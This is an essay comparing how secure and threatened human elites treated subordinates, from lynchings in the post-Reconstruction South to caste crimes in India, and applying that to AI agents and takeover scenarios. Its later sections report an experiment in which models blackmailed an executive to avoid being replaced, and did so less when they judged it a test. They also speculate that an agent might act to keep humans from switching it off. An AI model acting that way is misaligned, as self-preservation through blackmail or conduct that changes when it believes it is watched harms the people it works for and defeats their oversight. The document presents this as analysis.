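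In 1940, the psychologists Carl Hovland and Robert Sears proposed a broader economic cause after finding that lynchings tended to rise when the value of the cotton crop fell. They thought that frustrated people attack someone weaker, whether or not that person is to blame. If so, the Great Depression should have brought a wave of lynchings. Lynchings did increase, but only to a fraction of their earlier level. The Tuskegee Institute, a Black college in Alabama that kept a count, recorded 7 Black victims in 1929, 20 in 1930 and 24 in 1933, compared with 161 in 1892. Cheap cotton is also poor evidence of a threat to rank, because it impoverished Black farmers as well.

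Tolnay and Beck found little evidence for the political explanation. Brad Epperly and colleagues, writing for LSE (2019), disagreed. They argued that Black southerners threatened white Democrats mainly as voters, so researchers should look at when and where elections took place.

*Political Foundations of Racial Violence in the Post-Reconstruction South* (Testa and Williams 2026) compares southern counties where the Democrats, then the party of white supremacy, narrowly lost the presidential vote between 1880 and 1900 with counties where they narrowly won. Such close results are largely due to chance, so the two groups of counties should have been alike in other respects. Where the Democrats lost, a lynching of a Black person was nearly twice as likely in the next four years as where they won. Each state's electors were chosen statewide, so a county's presidential vote had little practical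 effect by itself and mattered mainly as a sign that the Democrats could lose.

Testa and Williams blame local elites, who spread stories of Black crime through newspapers after these defeats. Ottinger and Winkler (2022) studied such stories, most of them about alleged rapes. They looked at the 1892 presidential election, when the Populists, a farmers' party that appealed to poor people of both races, challenged the Democrats. They classed a county as threatened if the Populists won votes there and the Democrats' share fell from the previous one. Newspapers in threatened counties printed more of these stories in the following years, relative to other counties. Ottinger and Winkler think Democrats were trying to turn poor whites against potential Black allies.

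The people who felt threatened were therefore not always the ones who did the killing. Large landowners sometimes protected Black tenants from poor whites. In Mississippi around 1900, bands of white farmers known as whitecaps drove Black tenants off land that belonged to merchants and big planters. Some of these landowners helped prosecute the whitecaps because they wanted to keep their labour, as slave owners had before the war.

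The old elite's position was also more secure than it sounds. *Amnesty Policy and Elite Persistence in the Postbellum South* (2021) cites research showing that the families of wealthy slaveholders recovered much of their lost economic status within a generation. Few had to fear becoming sharecroppers. They did face new taxes, which Trevon Logan's *Whitelashing* connects with violence during Reconstruction, the period after the Civil War when Black men first held office across the South. An extra dollar of county tax per person in 1870 made a violent attack on a Black politician more than 25 per cent more likely. Some attackers may have cared more about their taxes than about their rank.

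A threat leads to violence only if elites can also attack without being punished. In North Carolina, an alliance of Republicans and Populists took power from the Democrats in the 1890s. Mettler and Lieberman write that white elites saw this, together with Black people's gains in property and office, as the end of their world. The worst violence came in November 1898, two days after the Democrats won back the legislature. Armed whites in Wilmington drove out the elected city government and killed at least 14 Black people, possibly more than 60. By then the threat was receding, and the attackers had little reason to fear the law.

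### Crimes against Dalits and Adivasis

A more recent test comes from India, where the subordinate groups can vote. Sharma (2015), in *Caste-based crimes and economic status*, examined whether crimes against Dalits and Adivasis (members of India's tribal communities) depend on how far ahead the upper castes are economically.

Upper castes seem to have attacked Dalits and Adivasis less where the spending gap between them was widening. Sharma used police records from 415 districts of crimes against Dalits and Adivasis by people outside the two groups, totalled for 2001–05 and 2006–10, and household spending from national surveys of 1999–2000 and 2004–05. Between the two surveys, average spending by Dalits and Adivasis fell from 71 to 64 per cent of upper-caste spending. She compared changes within each district, which removes the effect of anything that stayed the same there. A 10 per cent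 fall in the spending ratio went with about 3 per cent fewer recorded crimes.

The relationship came from changes in the upper castes' own spending. When it rose by 10 per cent, recorded crimes fell by 3.4 per cent, but changes in Dalit and Adivasi spending had no clear effect. This is as consistent with Hovland and Sears's idea of frustration as with a threat to rank. By contrast, Sharma cites a study of Hindu–Muslim riots by Anirban Mitra and Debraj Ray in which violence rose with Muslims' spending, while Hindus' spending either had no effect or reduced it.

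The kind of crime matters too:

- Robbery, arson and a mixed group of offences that includes trespass and intimidation fell by about 4 per cent when the spending ratio fell by 10 per cent.
- Murder, rape, kidnapping and assault showed no clear change.
- For offences of humiliation and exclusion, such as keeping Dalits from a well or forcing them to clear filth, the estimate was about as large as for all crimes together. But it was so imprecise that the true effect could easily be zero.

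Sharma therefore has evidence about attacks on property, and very little about the daily treatment of Dalits.

Even the result for property is uncertain, because victims often don't go to the police. In many villages, Dalits cannot enter the police station, and the records contain only about 100 crimes per 100,000 Dalits and Adivasis in five years. Comparing each district with itself over time corrects for under-reporting only if the share of crimes reported stays constant. If a widening gap makes Dalits more dependent on upper-caste employers, they may report fewer crimes while suffering just as many. Sharma warns against interpreting her results as causal.

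She also found that the police recorded fewer offences of humiliation where votes were spread over more parties, roughly a third fewer for each additional party of equal size. This rests on elections in only 18 states, but it makes sense if parties that face close competition need Dalit votes. In the American South of the 1890s, by contrast, white Democrats could stop Black people from voting instead of competing for their votes.

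### Experiments with stable and unstable rank

Experimenters can vary how secure a rank is while holding everything else constant. Bettencourt and colleagues (2001) conducted a meta-analysis of many studies of in-group bias, the tendency to favour one's own group. They examined whether status differences seemed stable and legitimate, and whether individuals could move between groups.

High-status groups were more biased overall, but the effect of status depended on whether the ranking seemed stable, whether it seemed deserved, and whether people could change groups. The effects of these three conditions depended on one another only when people judged traits unrelated to the ranking, such as friendliness when an experimenter had ranked the groups by creativity. High- and low-status groups were equally biased when the ranking seemed both unstable and undeserved and nobody could change groups.

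That combination resembles the American South after emancipation, when slavery was no longer legal but nobody could change race. This doesn't show that threatened elites become more biased, because the two groups could become equally biased if people at the bottom start to think better of themselves. Rating one's own group as friendlier also doesn't in itself harm anyone.

*The essential tension between leadership and power* (Maner and Mead, 2010) reports five experiments that came closer to studying actual mistreatment. *Dominance and Prestige* (Maner and Case, 2016) describes their general design. Some participants led a group but could lose the position, others led a group and could not lose it, and the rest worked in groups of equals. Leaders directed the work, evaluated the other members, and could give or withhold money or course credit. They then faced a decision in which protecting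 their position would make the group perform worse.

Most leaders did what was best for the group. The exceptions were leaders who strongly wanted to dominate and whose positions were insecure. In one experiment they kept a skilled member from influencing the task at all. Maner and Mead found that leaders stopped doing this when their group was competing with another, presumably because they needed their best people, as Highland chiefs had needed fighting men.

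These leaders could change places with the people below them, and this made some of them treat a likely successor worse, which is nearly the opposite of what Seneca hoped for. But they stood to lose little with the position, since the next leader could not physically punish them, and the risk of being enslaved might affect people differently.

Maner and Case suggest that unstable power may corrupt more than absolute power. Their experiments can't support this for slaveholders, because the secure leaders in them had little to gain by mistreating anyone, whereas a planter whose rank was safe still gained from every extra hour his slaves worked. The experiments show that insecurity can add a reason to harm able subordinates, but not that security removes the other reasons. They also come mostly from one laboratory, and an influential finding from the same period about power and perspective-taking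 failed to replicate in a much larger study.

### Few attacks where nobody resists

A low number of attacks on subordinates may mean that they have given up resisting. Suppose one master flogs every slave who leaves his estate without permission, and only two a year dare to try. His neighbour flogs half of those who leave, and forty a year do. The strict master orders two floggings a year and his neighbour orders twenty, so counting floggings would suggest that the strict master's slaves are freer, when they are actually less free.

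Violence by secure elites can also go uncounted. Barrow's whippings were legal and took place on his own land, so his plantation would have appeared peaceful in a tally of mob attacks. Van den Berghe's paternalistic systems look mild partly because masters punished people privately.

Elites that regain control of the law can use officials instead of mobs. In Political Science Now's *Rule by Violence, Rule by Law*, Epperly and colleagues argue that elites suppress votes through scattered violence when their government is weak or outsiders prevent it from restricting the vote, and that once those obstacles are gone, they use laws and need much less violence. Southern states restricted the vote with poll taxes and literacy tests between 1890 and 1908. American University's *Blood at the Ballot Box* reports that the Democratic Party's weakness predicted lynching only until such laws had shut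 out Black voters. In South Africa, van den Berghe saw police replace public shows of force with preventive arrests and "invisible repression in the prisons and labor camps".

Subordinates may also come to accept a ranking that looks permanent. *The Relationship Between Social Identification and System Justification*, another meta-analysis, found that members of low-status groups who identified more strongly with their group were more likely to think the social order fair, but only where status differences were stable or seemed legitimate. Even people who are proud of their group may therefore be less inclined to resist a secure elite, though these are correlations from surveys and experiments, not from studies of plantations.

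This objection can be used to dismiss any count of attacks that favours a secure elite, because it treats attacks as proof of harshness and their absence as proof of even greater harshness. Settling the matter requires a separate measure of how people lived, which few of these studies have.

| Evidence | What it measures | Kind of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Testa and Williams | Lynchings | Open violence |
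| *Whitelashing* | Attacks on Black politicians | Open violence |
| Ottinger and Winkler | Hostile newspaper stories | Incitement |
| Sharma | Crimes recorded by police | Attacks on people and property, and everyday humiliation |
| Bettencourt and colleagues | Ratings of one's own and another group | Bias, with no direct harm |
| Maner and Mead | Leaders' decisions about their group | Loss of influence |

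The white elite of the American South lost much of its security and then regained it, which allows a comparison within one society. In *One Kind of Freedom* (1977), the economists Roger Ransom and Richard Sutch estimated that Black southerners worked 28 to 37 per cent fewer hours per person after emancipation than under slavery, largely because women and children did less field work. Their daily lives became less harsh in this respect, even as white violence against them became more public.

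Disfranchisement reversed the process. Louisiana had about 130,000 registered Black voters in 1896 and about 1,300 in 1904. Some historians think violence and fraud had already ended most Black voting before the new laws. *A Poll Tax by Any Other Name* summarises J. Morgan Kousser's opposing argument that the laws played an important part. The economist Suresh Naidu (2012) measured the laws' effects by comparing neighbouring counties on either side of state borders. Poll taxes and literacy tests reduced the number of teachers per pupil in Black schools by 10 to 23 per cent, with no clear effect on white schools. He estimated that Black workers lost the equivalent of at least 15 per cent of their yearly income, while landowners gained.

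Meanwhile, Tuskegee's count of Black lynching victims fell by about three-quarters between the 1890s and the 1920s. Disfranchisement may have contributed, but so may Black migration to northern cities and Black campaigns against lynching. Still, as white rule became more secure, Black southerners became less likely to be killed by a mob, while their schools and incomes suffered.

It is hard to say how much of this deprivation came from the elite's feeling of safety. The laws that made white Democrats secure also took the vote from Black parents, who had used it to get teachers for their schools. Emancipation likewise made masters less secure by giving slaves the right to leave. Outside the laboratory, an elite is usually secure because its subordinates are weak, and it can underpay weak subordinates whether or not it feels safe.

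## What the comparison can say about AI agents

Some researchers expect companies to build AI agents (programs that pursue goals over long periods with little supervision) that outdo people at nearly every kind of work. If such an agent also expected to stay more capable than humans permanently, its rank would be secure, like that of a hereditary elite. The chance *p* that it would one day be in humans' position would be close to zero, so the argument from role reversal would give it no reason to treat humans fairly.

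AI agents might someday have status as secure as that of a hereditary elite. Present systems don't, because companies train them, restrict them and can switch them off.

Even an agent in that position might have to fear losing it, because later AIs could surpass it as it had surpassed humans. That would give it some reason to favour a general rule that the strong must spare the weak. But the rule it favoured might protect only outdated AIs, just as the medieval norm against enslaving Christians protected only Christians. Sparing humans also would not oblige its successors to spare it, which was the weak point in Seneca's argument too.

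So the comparison establishes only that one reason for fairness would be missing, and leaves open what else might restrain such an agent.

### Conquerors, bees and slave soldiers

Writers who warn about AI often compare it to conquerors. One long catalogue lists precedents for thirteen ways a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, could go wrong. Cortés and Pizarro brought down empires with small forces of Spaniards by exploiting their enemies' divisions. British settlers took Australia and treated Aboriginal institutions as if they didn't exist. The catalogue also includes Caribbean sugar slavery, as evidence that a profitable system can cause enormous suffering for generations if anyone who gives it up loses ground to rivals.

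These cases show that a gap in capability can be enough to dispossess people. They can't show how often the strong use such a gap, because a list of disasters leaves out the cases that ended without one. Others have instead counted relations between species. People protect bees because bees pollinate crops, mostly keep away from jellyfish, and ignore plankton. On this view, even an AI with goals unlike ours would probably cooperate with us, avoid us or ignore us. But that count depends just as much on which cases are included, and being ignored isn't always safe. People have destroyed many rainforest species without wishing them harm.

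Hereditary elites are a better sample in one respect, because they are selected by rank and not by how each case turned out. But they were all human, and nearly all lived off the work of the people below them, which makes them a worse sample in another respect.

In some precedents, humans can also be compared to the masters and AI systems to the subordinates. The sultans of Egypt bought boys from the steppe, cut them off from their families and trained them as cavalry, and in 1250 these slave soldiers, the Mamluks, took the throne. Their rise is a reason not to assume that AI systems will stay obedient if they are given control of armies or power grids. It is much weaker evidence of how the new masters would treat the old masters' subjects.

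### Humans as a declining aristocracy

The AI researcher Beren Millidge also compares humans to the elite. He was answering people who expect humanity to live comfortably off the work of AIs because it will own the capital, as landowners lived off rents. He pointed out that European landowners entered the Industrial Revolution with most of the capital and control of politics, but lost their dominance within one or two centuries, in many countries without violence. The new wealth came from factories and railways, which industrialists understood better than landowners did, and landowners couldn't buy a share of every new business.

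Millidge argued that even small losses, if repeated, would erode humans' share of capital. If humans began with all the capital and their share shrank by 1 per cent in each round of investment, they would have half after 69 rounds. If it shrank by half each round, which he thought closer to what happens in a fast-growing economy, they would have an eighth after three. He still expected people to live better than they do now for a long time, because total capital would be growing so fast.

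Matthew Barnett, who also writes about the economics of AI, accepted most of this but did not think it had to be bad. Many nobles profited from industry while their class declined, and he thought individual humans could also benefit from a peaceful loss of power. He proposed giving sophisticated AIs legal freedoms, because an AI that could pursue its aims lawfully would have less reason to rebel than one that humans treated as a slave.

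Some historical evidence supports that last argument, though unrest among Russia's former serfs rose after a reform that the nobles had shaped in their own interest. Grudgingly giving AIs partial freedom might be more dangerous at first than giving them full freedom or none.

The comparison with aristocrats has bigger problems. Nobles who prospered are easy to find, but revolutions killed or dispossessed many others. Critics also doubted that AIs would build up wealth as the middle classes had. Because AIs can be copied, competition between copies could push their pay down to the cost of running them. If AI workers were also loyal to their owners, humans might keep nearly all the wealth, like aristocrats whose industrialists and factory workers all worked to enrich them.

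Even if Millidge is right about the economics, a noble who lost his rank usually became an ordinary citizen. The courts still protected his house, and no manufacturer could flog him. We therefore can't infer from his decline what happens to people who fall into the power of those who overtake them.

### Whether an AI would care a little

The powerless creatures Hume imagined could rely only on human compassion. Slaves and serfs at least had masters who felt pain, had once been children and could recognise grief. This often did them little good, but an AI agent might not have even this much in common with humans.

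Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, argues in *Niceness is unnatural* that human kindness depends on many details of how human minds work. He thinks a mind that differed in those details probably wouldn't be anything humans would call nice. He adds that power corrupts humans and might corrupt an AI in a different way that nobody knew to guard against.

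Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, thought this far too confident. He agreed that many accidents made humans kind, but argued that nobody had shown these accidents were unusually favourable, and that other minds would have accidents of their own. AI systems also learn by imitating humans, many of whom are kind, and training rewards them for being kind to people. He thought that arguments like Soares's could lower the chance of a slightly kind AI to a half or somewhat less, but nowhere near zero.

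Slight kindness might be enough, because an AI with the resources of many star systems might be able to give humans a good life with a trillionth of what it had. Christiano accepted a rough estimate that leaving the Earth habitable would delay its expansion by about a month. No planter or chief could ever be generous with so little sacrifice. MacLeod of MacLeod ruined himself by feeding Skye, and Robert Carter gave up much of a fortune. A month's delay is a small sacrifice only for a patient agent, though. Christiano still put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50 per cent, partly because people could die in the fighting and partly because other motives might outweigh a little kindness.

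Soares replied that there are many ways to care about what weaker creatures want. An AI might grant people's wishes even if that ruined them, or change people into something it liked better. He guessed that if humans met a young alien species, they would want to teach it the meaning of friendship instead of just giving it what it asked for. Christiano answered that people who are trying to help usually notice when the other side hates the help, and try something else. By the end, Soares had shifted slightly and gave at least a one in a thousand chance that an AI would keep humans alive but warp them.

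The historical record supports Christiano on cost. Masters' sympathy failed much more often when acting on it would have cost them money than when it was nearly free. The record supports Soares on whether helpers listen to the people they help. The Sutherland family thought they were rescuing the tenants they evicted, and went ahead despite the tenants' protests.

Masters tended to reserve the little kindness they showed for a favourite nurse or driver. Similarly, an AI that cared slightly about humans might be devoted to a few thousand of them and consider itself kind.

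### What training changes

In one respect, humans are better placed than the subordinates of every historical elite, who had very little say in what their future masters valued. An enslaved nurse might bring up a planter's son, but she could not decide what he would believe about slavery. Humans now choose the examples and rewards that shape AI systems, and can discard a system whose behaviour they dislike.

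How far this helps depends on whether good behaviour in training reflects values that would survive a large gain in power. Slaveholders' sons also learned Christian precepts. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, argues that an AI with motives quite unlike ours could still be reliable enough to use. Carlsmith is more hopeful about this than Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's founder. But he calls it extremely dangerous to depend on "strange alien drives" to stop AIs smarter than us from taking power, and wants us to get out of that situation quickly if it arises.

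Experiments on language models, the systems behind chatbots, can test a small part of this. In *Speciesism in AI*, Jotautaitė, Caviola, Brewster and Hagendorff (2025) studied how models judge the treatment of animals. They asked models to assess 1,003 items about animals, answer questionnaires that people had also answered, and write passages about harming animals. The models reliably recognised statements that discriminated against animals but rarely condemned those statements. Much like people, they were more willing to excuse harm to farm animals than to other animals.

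The most relevant result concerns choices about whom to save. Models chose one human over several animals more often than people did. But they showed no preference for the human when the descriptions gave the human and the animal equal mental capacities, and they tended to save the animal when it was the more capable. The researchers tentatively suggest that the models were weighing mental capacity rather than species. If that is right, humans would be at a disadvantage if a future agent more capable than them kept the habit.

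That result supports only limited conclusions about future agents. The models answered hypothetical questions, with no animal in their power and nothing to gain from mistreating one. They had also learned from human writing, which often ranks creatures by intelligence, and different training might produce different answers.

A second experiment concerns agents whose position is under threat. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, put 16 models from several developers in charge of email at a fictional firm. Each model learned from the messages that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each tried to blackmail him in 96 per cent of runs. None of the models tried blackmail when they faced no threat of replacement and their goals did not conflict with the company's.

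The researchers built the scenario to leave the model almost no option but blackmail, so these percentages don't measure how often models would blackmail someone in an ordinary office. The executive also had power over the model, which makes him a poor stand-in for a slave or a serf. The result fits better with the history of elites that feared losing their position. It suggests that a very capable agent might be more dangerous, in one way, while humans could still replace it than afterward. Once secure, the agent would have less reason to attack people and perhaps no reason to look after them. Companies have since replaced the models in both studies, and neither study gave a model lasting power over anyone weaker.

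### Rulers who don't need workers

The largest difference between hereditary elites and AI agents is probably that the elites needed their subordinates. Even a planter who felt nothing for his slaves needed them alive, whereas an AI agent with robots and copies of itself might not need humans for anything.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and states have served people fairly well because they needed people to function. About 60 per cent of American national income goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending equals about 70 per cent of it. If AIs did the work, money would stop flowing mainly to workers, and strikes and boycotts would lose their force. In the milder outcome the paper describes, people stay well off but lose their say in what the economy is for. In the worse one, AIs make better use of land and energy than humans do and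 bid prices beyond what humans can pay. This could happen without any AI plotting against people, because firms that keep people in charge would lose business to firms that don't.

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, make a similar argument about the people and companies who will own the AI. They write that powerful actors look after ordinary people because those people bring in money or can threaten their hold on power. Some states already get their money from oil and other resources instead. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each had slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from these resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had been under a single autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109.

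The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who made this comparison, attribute such differences to the threat of revolt, which pushed some rulers to build welfare states. In The Intelligence Curse, Drago and Laine give three reasons for not relying on this threat. The ruler would still rather spend the money on something else, he can go back to repression later, and AI surveillance and cheap armed drones could make revolt hopeless. They put more hope in the example of Norway, which was a stable democracy with an honest civil service before it found oil.

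In both works, the dominant party is at first a government or a company, probably led by humans. These rulers would resemble historical elites more closely than an AI agent ruling in its own right would, because they would share their subjects' feelings and might have relatives among them.

The history of forced labour complicates the idea that being needed protects people. Elites that depended heavily on their subordinates' labour often treated them worst, because the labour was the reason for holding them. Kulveit and colleagues write that past systems eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs. Jamaica's sugar estates failed to meet those needs but lasted a very long time, because the planters needed workers but could replace individual ones.

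An AI agent with no use for human labour would at least have no reason to force people to work as they were forced to in the cane fields at harvest. The danger would be more like the Highland clearances, when chiefs who no longer needed soldiers wanted the land for sheep, or the end of halipratha, when landowners stopped feeding servants who brought them no status. Humans would be using land, sunlight and electricity that the agent could use for something else. Tenants can be worse off when a lord wants their land cleared than when he exploits them, though a rich lord may leave them where they are because moving them isn't worth the trouble.

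All this assumes that AI keeps improving until people have nothing left to offer. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) identifies this assumption of uninterrupted progress in several accounts of gradual disempowerment, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues. If progress stalled while AIs still needed people for some jobs, those people would keep some leverage, as a village's only blacksmith kept his share of the grain.

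Humans also currently have leverage that slaves never had, because they own the chips and power stations and can turn them off. But elites that feared their subordinates mostly spent money on guards and patrols before they made concessions. Likewise, an agent that thought humans might switch it off could look for ways to stop them.

### Duty, standing and belief

Lords kept up their duties longest where their reputation depended on it. AI agents could face similar pressure if many of them dealt with one another and thought badly of any that mistreated humans. They might also value human dependants for the rank they conferred, as the Anavils of Gujarat valued their farm servants. It is hard to guess whether AIs would care about reputation or rank. If they did, judging from history, the protection would last only until they found another way to impress each other.

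A duty instilled by training would not depend on others watching. Developers already train models to follow written principles, and a principle of care for humans could in theory hold even for an agent that gained nothing from it. Many chiefs also sincerely believed in *dùthchas*, and that belief weakened over two or three generations of living in Edinburgh and London. An AI might keep a principle for longer than a family of chiefs did, since it need not grow old and be succeeded by an heir with different views. But if AIs came to design and train their successors, the duty could weaken with each new generation.

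Masters learned from religion that God was watching and would judge them. The closest equivalent for an AI is the suspicion that it is being tested. In the blackmail experiment, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in about 55 per cent of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in about 7 per cent of those where it wrote that it was being tested. An agent that could never rule out a test might keep behaving well after humans had lost the power to punish it.

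Christiano has put less weight on kindness as such than on the possibility that an AI might spare humans as part of a bargain, perhaps with civilisations or AIs elsewhere that care what happens to them. Such a bargain would partly serve the same purpose as role reversal, because the agent would be thinking about powers equal to its own.

Most Christian slaveholders kept their slaves despite believing in a judge who saw everything, while the threat of disownment led many Quakers to free theirs. This record is discouraging, because a watcher who might exist seems to restrain people much less than real neighbours do.

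### Courts and kind masters

Outside law helped subordinates most when its enforcers were stronger than the masters and did not share their interests. Human courts and governments now hold that position over AI systems. They would lose it if AI agents became strong enough to ignore them, and the only authority left over those agents might then be other AIs. These might restrain the agents, like a distant king with his own reasons to check the planters, or side with them, like Thomas Ruffin, a judge who owned slaves. Humans would do best if some of the most capable AIs were reliably loyal to them, which again depends on training.

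The philosopher Robert Sparrow thinks that even success in training would not be enough. *Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow 2023) starts from a 1970 remark by Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, that if we are lucky, computers might decide to keep us as pets. Sparrow objects to being a pet, however kind the owner. He relies on Philip Pettit's republican theory of freedom, in which one person dominates another if he can interfere in the other's choices without having to take account of the other's interests as that person judges them. He dominates the other even if he never uses this power, so a slave whose master never whips him is still dominated, because he lives by the master's permission.

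Sparrow argues that even a friendly superintelligence would dominate us, whether it interfered only for our good or only after asking us what we wanted. He thinks power is compatible with freedom only if the people under it can contest its decisions and ultimately remove the ruler, which nobody could do to a superintelligence. Even if its designers guaranteed that it would never want to harm us, he thinks it would still dominate us as long as it could harm us if it wanted to. It would have to be incapable of acting against us, and he doubts that anyone could impose such a limit. He concludes that if there is a real risk of creating a superintelligence, we have strong reason to halt the research that leads to it.

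Much of the historical record supports his view that permission is weak. Bennet Barrow's Christmas gifts and the land that serfs at Voshchazhnikovo held in their lord's name lasted only as long as the master chose. People who depended on a good master also had to keep him in a good mood and worry about his debts and heirs.

But Sparrow's test does not distinguish between a kind master and a cruel one, and the people who lived under them would have. By that test, Mira, whom John Hoover tortured to death, and the people on Robert Carter's plantations were equally unfree until Carter signed his deed. If humans ever came under the power of AI agents, how those agents behaved would matter enormously, even if nothing they did could make their subjects free.

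Carter's deed bound his heirs because a court could enforce it. An AI agent that wanted to protect humans from its own successors would have to find or help build a court that those successors could not overrule.
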